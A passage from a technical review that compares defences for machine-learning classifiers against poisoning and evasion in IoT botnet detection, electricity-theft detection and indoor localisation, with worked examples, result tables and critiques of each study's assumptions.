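*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against label flipping that uses accuracy reported by each device instead of examining the updates. Each device measures how often the current shared model agrees with the device's labels and reports the result to the server. A device with flipped labels should report low accuracy, because the model has learned mostly from honest devices.

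The server raises or lowers a device's trust by 0.1 times the squared difference between that device's accuracy and the average accuracy. Suppose 40 of 100 devices are malicious, and the model agrees with 5% of their labels and 95% of the honest devices' labels. The average accuracy is then 59%. A malicious device loses 0.1 × 0.54², or about 0.029, which is more than its initial trust of 0.01, so its trust falls to zero. The server then rescales the trust scores, uses them to weight the updates, and excludes any device whose trust has been below a threshold in six rounds.

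Rahman and colleagues tested this with 40% of the devices maliciously swapping labels in fixed pairs, such as 0 with 1. The table gives the shared model's accuracy, averaged over all training rounds. "Uneven" means that the mix of classes varied between devices.

| Method | Digits, even | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 51.9% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Median | 96.1% | 63.9% | 60.9% |
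| Trimmed mean | 96.2% | 63.8% | 59.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 97.5% | 32.9% | 44.1% |
| AntiFLipper | 97.1% | 70.1% | 68.2% |

AntiFLipper found every malicious device within 18 rounds and excluded no honest ones. FoolsGold, which distrusts devices that send very similar updates, produced a model that was only 0.36% accurate when the digit images were divided evenly among devices. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the model had apparently learned the attackers' swapped labels. Accuracy was 3.58% on unevenly divided digits, which Rahman and colleagues link to differences between honest devices, but that cannot explain the lower accuracy on evenly divided ones.

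AntiFLipper assumes that attackers can falsify labels but not the accuracy they report, so each device needs protected software. An attacker who could report a figure close to the average would avoid the penalty. Rahman and colleagues did not test false accuracy reports, attackers who flip only some of their labels, or attackers who coordinate to stay above the threshold. If a device relabelled only the traffic from an infected camera, and that traffic made up 1% of the device's records, its accuracy might fall by one percentage point. The penalty would then be about 0.00001, too small to notice.

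An honest device whose data stay unusual can also lose trust until the server excludes it. The experiments used only one degree of unevenness, so they do not show how soon that would happen.

### Location and theft data

SAFELOC, the indoor-location defence by Singampalli and colleagues, is meant to handle both poisoning and differences between phones. The fingerprints may offer a way to tell the two apart. If a phone reads every access point 5 dB too low, a fingerprint of (−40, −60, −70) becomes (−45, −65, −75), but the differences between access points stay the same. A false position label instead pairs a place with the wrong set of differences between access points. The server never receives the fingerprints, so the phones would have to make this comparison.

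Takiddin and co-authors have also worked on theft detectors that withstand poisoned meter data. A single thief can produce many false records, which matters for any defence that tolerates only a limited number of them. If a utility used certified voting with 101 models and assigned each day of readings to a model by its contents, one thief's 365 false days would reach nearly all of the models. Assigning readings by customer number would confine them to one model. A vote of 70 to 31 would then withstand false data from any 19 customers, however many days each of them falsified, as long as the models shared nothing learned from the readings. But this would work only for a general detector, since a thief may control all the data used to train a customer-specific one.

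## Defences that protect a deployed classifier

A classifier trained on clean data can still be evaded with altered inputs. An operator can defend against this by training the classifier on such inputs or trying to detect them as they arrive. Checks outside the classifier can also compare its inputs with evidence that is harder to falsify.

### Training against the worst alteration

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the recorded examples. Adversarial training assumes that an attacker will replace each input x with the most harmful version in a set A(x) of possible alterations. The operator therefore solves a min-max problem:

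min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in A(x) of loss(f(x′; θ), y) ].

For a neural network, the training program runs an attack on a batch of examples, adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered versions, and repeats with the next batch. With a 40-step attack, each adjustment needs about 41 gradient calculations instead of one, but the finished classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one. This training does not prove that the classifier resists every allowed alteration, because the attack used in training may miss the worst one.

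If A(x) leaves out changes that malware can make, the classifier stays vulnerable to them. Novo's retrained detector, for example, remained vulnerable to much longer connections. If A(x) includes impossible changes, the classifier may lose accuracy defending against traffic that no device can send. Benign users have no reason to evade a botnet detector, so for their traffic A(x) should contain only x itself.

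Electricity theft is hard to defend against because a thief who controls the meter can report any readings. A(x), the set of readings the thief can report in place of the true readings x, therefore includes those of some honest household, and no training can separate two identical inputs. The operator can at best limit A(x) to readings that make the bill much lower than the true one, but a thief in a large house can still report the readings of a small one.

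### A2PM on IoT traffic

Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, distinguish two constraints on altered traffic. The traffic must be valid, so that a network could carry it, and coherent, so that it still serves its purpose. Suppose the gaps between packets in a flood range from 0.01 to 0.5 seconds. Raising the shortest gap to 0.8 seconds and leaving the longest at 0.5 is invalid, because the shortest gap would exceed the longest. Raising both to 0.8 is valid but incoherent, because the flood would be too slow to overload a server.

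The Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM) learns which values and combinations of values occur in each class of attack and keeps its alterations within those patterns. It was used on four tree-based classifiers: a random forest, XGBoost, the similar LightGBM, and an isolation forest, which flags records that a few random splits can separate from the rest. Adversarial training added one altered copy of each malicious record to the training data. Because decision trees have no gradients to follow, this single round of alterations replaces the repeated search in the min-max problem.

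They then attacked the ordinary and the hardened classifiers separately. The attacker saw only the predicted class and had up to 30 tries per record. On IoT-23, a collection of traffic from infected devices, all four classifiers caught over 99% of unaltered malicious records. The attack reduced XGBoost's detection rate to 68.4%, the lowest of the four. After adversarial training, the isolation forest caught 99.98% of malicious records with and without the attack.

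The effect was larger on Bot-IoT, where the attack reduced LightGBM's detection rate to 26.0% and the isolation forest's to 34.3%. After adversarial training, every classifier except the isolation forest stayed above 97%. The isolation forest detected fewer than 85% of malicious records even without an attack.

These scores leave out false alarms, because Vitorino and colleagues calculated accuracy only on malicious records. A program that always raised an alarm would score 100%. The omission matters most for Bot-IoT, whose training set held about 334 benign records and 468,000 malicious ones. Adding the altered copies doubled the number of malicious records, so a classifier could reach even higher training accuracy by labelling everything malicious.

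The attacker in this test knew more than a real one probably would, since malware rarely has access to the detector's classification of its traffic. But A2PM's coherence rule also limited the attacker to values up to the highest already recorded for that type of attack. A botnet operator could well find a slower scan or a longer connection that exceeds this limit and still works.

### A forest trained on votes

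In *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019) hardened a random forest without training it on altered traffic. They first trained an ordinary random forest and recorded how its trees voted on each training example. If 69 of 100 trees voted "malicious", the example's label became 0.69 instead of 1. A second forest learned to predict these softer labels and raised an alarm when its prediction rounded to 1. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The softer labels are meant to make the second forest less dependent on small differences in a few features.

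The test used recordings of six botnet families from a Czech university network. The attacker could increase one or more of a connection's duration, outgoing bytes, incoming bytes and total packets, which gives 15 combinations. For each combination, the increases came in nine sizes, from one second, byte or packet to 120 seconds, 1,024 bytes and 100 packets. Across the six families, this produced 810 altered datasets (15 × 9 × 6). The program also updated dependent features, such as packets per second. The table gives the average detection rates.

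| Forest | Unaltered traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.84% | 25.73% |
| Retrained with a tenth of the altered records | 96.95% | 49.87% |
| Trained on votes | 97.51% | 51.52% |

The forest trained on votes clearly beat the ordinary one on 759 of the 810 datasets and was about equal on the other 51. It still missed nearly half of the altered traffic. Malware is likely to alter all its connections in the same way, so a change that hides one may hide the rest. If misses were independent, ten altered connections would all go undetected only about once in 1,400 attempts.

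An average over 810 datasets also understates what an informed attacker could do. Longer durations alone hardly affected the forest trained on votes, but changing several features at once did much more damage, so an attacker who knew this would change several. Apruzzese and colleagues did not design an attack against their own defence. They acknowledge that other researchers have evaded distilled neural networks, but consider those attacks unrealistic because the attacker had full control of the detector.

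Retraining on altered records achieved about 50% in the test on Czech data, compared with over 97% for most classifiers in the A2PM test on Bot-IoT, probably because the tests differed. The Czech training data had 20 benign connections for every malicious one, so there was plenty of benign traffic for altered traffic to resemble, while Bot-IoT has almost none. The fixed increases could also push a feature above any value recorded for that botnet, which A2PM does not allow.

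### Leaving out what is cheap to change

Another way to protect the forest is to remove the features that an attacker can change easily. A linear detector shows how to choose them. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j and cⱼ the attacker's cost of changing it by one unit. To lower the detector's score by s, the attacker uses the feature with the best ratio, so the cheapest attack costs

s · min over j of (cⱼ / |wⱼ|).

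Suppose an attacker has to lower the detector's score by 6. Duration has a weight of 2, so the attacker must change it by 3 units, which takes 3 units of effort at 1 per unit. The number of packets received has a weight of 3, so it must change by only 2 units, but this takes 20 units of effort at 10 per unit. Removing duration from the detector therefore makes evasion take almost seven times as much effort, provided the other features offer no easier route.

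Removing the features an attacker can change makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary traffic. When Apruzzese and colleagues removed the four features they had let the attacker change, the forest's detection rate on unaltered traffic fell from 96.8% to 89.7%. Its precision fell from 97.7% to 85.0%, which means roughly seven times as many false alarms. The original feature list also contained quantities that depend on those four, such as bytes per packet. An operator would have to remove these too, because the attacker could still change them, and accuracy would probably fall further.

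Some easily manipulated features may deserve removal even without an attacker. In *Comprehensive Botnet Detection by Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2024) altered one traffic feature at a time, along with the features that depend on it, to fool a substitute neural network. They then tested the successful records on other classifiers. One method changed the sender's hop counter, which limits how many routers a packet may pass through. On the botnet dataset ISOT, a random forest misclassified about 90% of the records that had fooled the substitute this way. A sender can freely choose the counter's starting value. The malicious and normal traffic in ISOT also came from different networks, so the forest may have used the counter to recognise the network instead of the botnet.

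### Comparing explanations

A separate detector can look for signs that someone has altered an input. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this with Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature influences a classifier's output. Alani and colleagues used these values to find a detector's weak spot. Sharma, Xue and colleagues use them for defence, on the theory that the pattern of feature influence is unusual when traffic has been altered.

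For each connection, the program calculates the contributions of 39 features to a neural network's prediction. An auto-encoder that has learned to reproduce the contributions for unaltered traffic then tries to reproduce these. If z is the list of contributions and ẑ the auto-encoder's version, the program flags the connection when

‖z − ẑ‖² > 0.02.

Sharma and colleagues set this threshold so that 99% of unaltered validation records fell below it. In the test, the features' contributions looked very different for unaltered traffic and for traffic altered by a fast gradient sign attack. Time between packets, for example, moved from 33rd in the ranking to second.

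The detector wrongly flagged 45 of 10,000 unaltered records. It missed 52 of 10,000 records altered by the fast gradient sign method, 96 altered by DeepFool and none of those altered by projected gradient descent. A comparison detector that used adversarial training raised 265 false alarms and missed between 790 and 3,351 records, depending on the attack.

The attacker in this experiment knew everything about the classifier but ignored the detector. An attacker who knew about both could search for an input that is classified as benign and whose feature contributions also look normal. Sharma and colleagues did not test this attack. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published detectors of altered images with attacks designed to evade them, so success against an unaware attacker is weak evidence that a detector would stop an informed one.

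The attacks also ignored the limits on real traffic. Records that no network could produce may be easy to detect, and simple consistency rules might catch many of them. In the paper's formulas, the auto-encoder is trained only on the contributions for malicious traffic. The classifier labels the traffic that evades it "benign", so an operator would have to run the check on all traffic with that label, most of which really is benign. The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate for this traffic. Even at the overall rate of 0.45%, a network with a million connections a day would produce 4,500 false alarms daily.

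One table in the paper looks faulty. For every feature, it gives the same average contribution under the fast gradient sign method as under DeepFool, although the two methods alter inputs differently and the detector missed a different number of records under each. The paper's analysis of which features each attack affects is therefore unreliable.

### Refusing to decide

A classifier can also withhold uncertain predictions and pass those cases to an analyst. Conformal prediction does this by comparing a new input with a set of labelled examples kept aside for calibration. It needs a measure of strangeness, such as the share of trees that vote against a proposed class. If k of the n calibration examples are at least as strange as the new input, the proposed class receives the value

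p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).

If nine of the 999 calibration examples are at least as strange as the new input, p is 1%. The system then withholds the prediction if the operator has set the minimum p at 5%.

Yumlembam and colleagues added a step that accepts or rejects each prediction. They applied it to a decision tree on the ISCX botnet data and a random forest on ISOT, and chose the limits for acceptance to balance keeping correct predictions against rejecting wrong ones.

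| Data | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ISCX | 91.28% | 58.20% |
| ISOT | 93.09% | 98.94% |

The analyst's workload depends on how often the classifier errs. If it misclassified 5,000 of 100,000 connections, the system would, at the ISCX rates, reject about 2,900 wrong predictions and 8,300 correct ones, so about three-quarters of the analyst's cases would be correct predictions. The other 2,100 wrong predictions would get through.

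With a 5% limit, conformal prediction guarantees that it will wrongly rule out the true class at most about 5% of the time, provided new inputs statistically resemble the calibration examples. An evasion attack breaks that condition because the attacker chooses the inputs. The method is most useful against alterations that stop just past the decision boundary, where trees tend to disagree. An attacker who knows about the method can move further into the benign region, as D2TC does when it shifts traffic towards the benign average. The attacker can also overwhelm the analyst with borderline traffic. Yumlembam and colleagues report no attack aimed at the rejection step.

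They also retrained the classifiers on altered records. The decision tree, which had misclassified all 1.9 million altered ISCX records they collected, then misclassified only 121. This shows that the tree had learned to recognise the old attack, but gives little information about how it would perform against a new one.

### CALLOC and SENTINEL

Designers of indoor-location systems have mostly relied on adversarial training. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Indoor Localization* (2022) introduced one such system, AdvLoc. Danish Gufran and Sudeep Pasricha proposed another, CALLOC, in 2023. It trains on progressively harder attacks and uses an attention network to learn which parts of a fingerprint to weight most heavily.

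*SENTINEL*, by Gufran, Anandathirtha and Pasricha, combines adversarial training with a capsule network. A capsule is a group of neurons that outputs a vector instead of the single number an ordinary artificial neuron outputs. The vector's length indicates how strongly a pattern is present, and its direction describes the pattern's properties, such as its position in the fingerprint. A "squash" function keeps the length below 1 by turning a length of r into r²/(1 + r²), so a length of 3 becomes 0.9 and a length of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Capsules in the next layer stand for reference points, and the network strengthens the connections between capsules whose outputs agree.

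The tests covered five buildings and eight kinds of phone, although all the training fingerprints came from one phone. The simulated attacks altered the readings from anywhere between none and all of the access points, using the fast gradient sign method and two stronger methods. In a second test, the researchers set up to five rogue devices, each imitating one real access point. The table gives each model's mean location error as a multiple of the best SENTINEL version's error.

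| Model | Adversarial training | Simulated attacks | Real rogue devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALLOC | Yes | 1.55 | 1.65 |
| AdvLoc | Yes | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| SENTINEL's network alone | No | 2.82 | 2.27 |
| CNNLoc, a convolutional network | No | 3.13 | 2.34 |
| VITAL, a transformer | No | 3.50 | 2.80 |

Under simulated attack, CALLOC's mean error was about 1.55 times SENTINEL's, and VITAL's was about 3.5 times SENTINEL's. Most of the improvement seems to come from adversarial training. Without it, SENTINEL's capsule network was only about 10% better than the convolutional network in the simulated attacks and 3% better against the rogue devices.

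Adversarial training also reduced SENTINEL's errors when there was no attack. Gufran and colleagues attribute this to the altered fingerprints used in training, which they say made the model less sensitive to differences between phones. The model takes up 8.07 megabytes, small enough for most phones.

The simulated attacks on SENTINEL probably failed to find the worst changes an attacker could make. SENTINEL's error stopped rising once the attack altered about half of the access points, or once the limit on each change reached about 0.2. The largest limit was 0.5. If that means half of the scale from −100 to 0 dBm, an attacker could change every reading by 50 dB, more than enough to turn one place's fingerprint into another's, and no model could locate a phone correctly from the fingerprint of a different place.

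A known side effect of training on one-step attacks could explain this. The network may learn misleading gradients, which stop gradient-based attacks without making the model robust. This would also explain why the version trained on the one-step fast gradient sign method outperformed those trained on stronger attacks, a result that Gufran and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The test with rogue devices avoids this problem because it uses no gradients, and the same version of SENTINEL did best there too. But those devices affected at most five access points and did not adjust their signals to produce a chosen position.

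Other designs try to clean a fingerprint before the location model receives it. *Secure Indoor Localization Against Adversarial Attacks Using DCGAN* uses a generative network to remove alterations from channel state information, and *TransGAN-Based Secure Indoor Localization Against Adversarial Attacks* proposes a generative defence for signal strengths. An attacker who knew about such a network could treat it and the location model as one model and search for a signal that fools the combination.

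### Comparing a feeder with its meters

The cheapest evidence against a false reading is often another measurement. A utility can install a meter on the feeder, the line that supplies a neighbourhood, and calculate

gap = electricity supplied − estimated losses in the lines − sum of the household readings.

Suppose 100 homes each use 30 kWh a day, and the utility's estimate of the losses is typically wrong by 30 kWh a day. A thief who reports 0.28 kWh, the average in the black-box attack on Li and colleagues' recurrent network, creates a gap of 29.7 kWh between actual and reported use. On a single day, the utility could not distinguish this gap from a normal error. Over 30 days, the gap grows to about 890 kWh, while independent daily errors would typically add up to 30 × √30, or about 164 kWh. A constant error in the estimated losses would accumulate as steadily as the theft, so the utility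 has to measure those losses well.

The comparison also detects thieves who bypass the meter, because the stolen electricity still passes through the feeder, but it does not identify them. If a magnet hides half of one home's consumption, the gap will rise and fall with that home's reported use, which helps the technician decide where to inspect first. A thief who invents the readings leaves no such pattern. A thief could close the gap by raising a neighbour's readings, but this requires access to a second meter, and the neighbour may complain about the bill.

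### What a signature can prove

A meter can digitally sign each reading with a secret key, and the utility can check the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who changes the reading on its way to the utility invalidates the signature. If each signed message also includes a time or a serial number, the utility can also reject old readings that an attacker resends. Signatures protect against attacks on the data link, but they require some computation and secure key storage in every meter.

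A signature proves that the holder of the key sent a number, but not that the number is true. If a thief uses a magnet or a bypass, the meter correctly signs a false measurement. If an attacker controls the meter's software, the meter may sign any number the attacker chooses. Signatures also don't help against botnets, because an infected camera's traffic does come from the camera.

Radio positioning has the same limitation. If access points signed their broadcasts, a transmitter without the key could not forge their messages, which would have made the attack on Skyhook harder. But the signature does not cover the strength at which a message arrives. An attacker could still weaken the signal with an obstacle, or record it and immediately rebroadcast it elsewhere, without invalidating the signature.

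### Redundant anchors and robust matching

A system can detect a false signal by checking whether the signals from several transmitters fit the same geometry. Suppose four anchors, devices at known positions, stand at the corners of a square with 10-metre sides and a phone is in the centre. Its true distance to each anchor is 7.1 metres. If an attacker makes one distance appear to be 12 metres, no point fits all four measurements. The system can then leave out one measurement at a time. The remaining three fit a single point only when it leaves out the false one.

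*Sec5GLoc* (2025) applies this idea to 5G networks. Its neural network uses differences between arrival times at several anchors and gives less weight to signals that do not fit the geometry. An operator might also be able to recognise an attack from these weights. The protection depends on having more anchors than are needed to calculate a position, and on the attacker not controlling enough of them to make a false position look consistent. Dishonest sensors can similarly blind a fusion centre once they make up a large enough fraction of its sensors.

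Fingerprinting systems can become more robust without new equipment. In 2005, Zang Li, Wade Trappe and colleagues proposed comparing fingerprints by the median difference between readings instead of the Euclidean distance. Suppose two places have the following fingerprints, and an attacker lowers the first reading of a phone at place A to −100 dBm.

| | Five readings (dBm) | Euclidean distance to the phone | Median difference |
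|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | −100, −60, −70, −50, −65 | | |
| Place A | −40, −60, −70, −50, −65 | 60 | 0 |
| Place B | −60, −45, −55, −62, −78 | 48.6 | 15 |

The Euclidean distance puts the phone at B, while the median correctly puts it at A. The median difference from A stays at 0 if the attacker falsifies two of the five readings, but not if they falsify three. The median also discards information. In the earlier example with three access points, one had the same reading at both places. If the attacker changes the first reading to match B's, the median difference is 0 for both places, and the system cannot choose between them.

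### How the defences compare

An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it to defeat the specific defence in use. The table's second column gives the attacker's access in the test, except in the last three rows, where it gives the access that the defence is meant to withstand.

| Defence | Attacker's access | Cost without an attack | Equipment or computing cost | Adaptive attack tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
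| Training with A2PM | Predicted classes, 30 tries per record | False alarms not reported | None after training | Yes, with A2PM itself |
| Forest trained on votes | None; fixed changes to four features | None; detection rose by 0.7 points | Training takes 2.7 times as long | No |
| Removing attackable features | Control of those features | Detection fell by 7 points | None | No |
| Comparing explanations | Full access to the classifier | 0.45% of unaltered records flagged | Shapley values and a second network for every connection | No |
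| Conformal rejection | A substitute model | 7–9% of correct predictions withheld | Little computing, but analysts' time | None reported |
| SENTINEL | Gradients, or up to five rogue devices | None; errors fell | 8.07 MB on the phone | Gradient attacks only |
| Feeder comparison | One household's meter | Alarms when the utility misjudges losses | One meter per feeder | Not tested here; a neighbour's inflated reading would hide the theft |
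| Signed readings | The data link | None | A protected key in every meter | Not tested here; a false measurement gets a valid signature |
| Median matching | Fewer than half of the access points | Some places become harder to tell apart | Negligible | Not tested here; falsifying more than half of the readings can defeat it |
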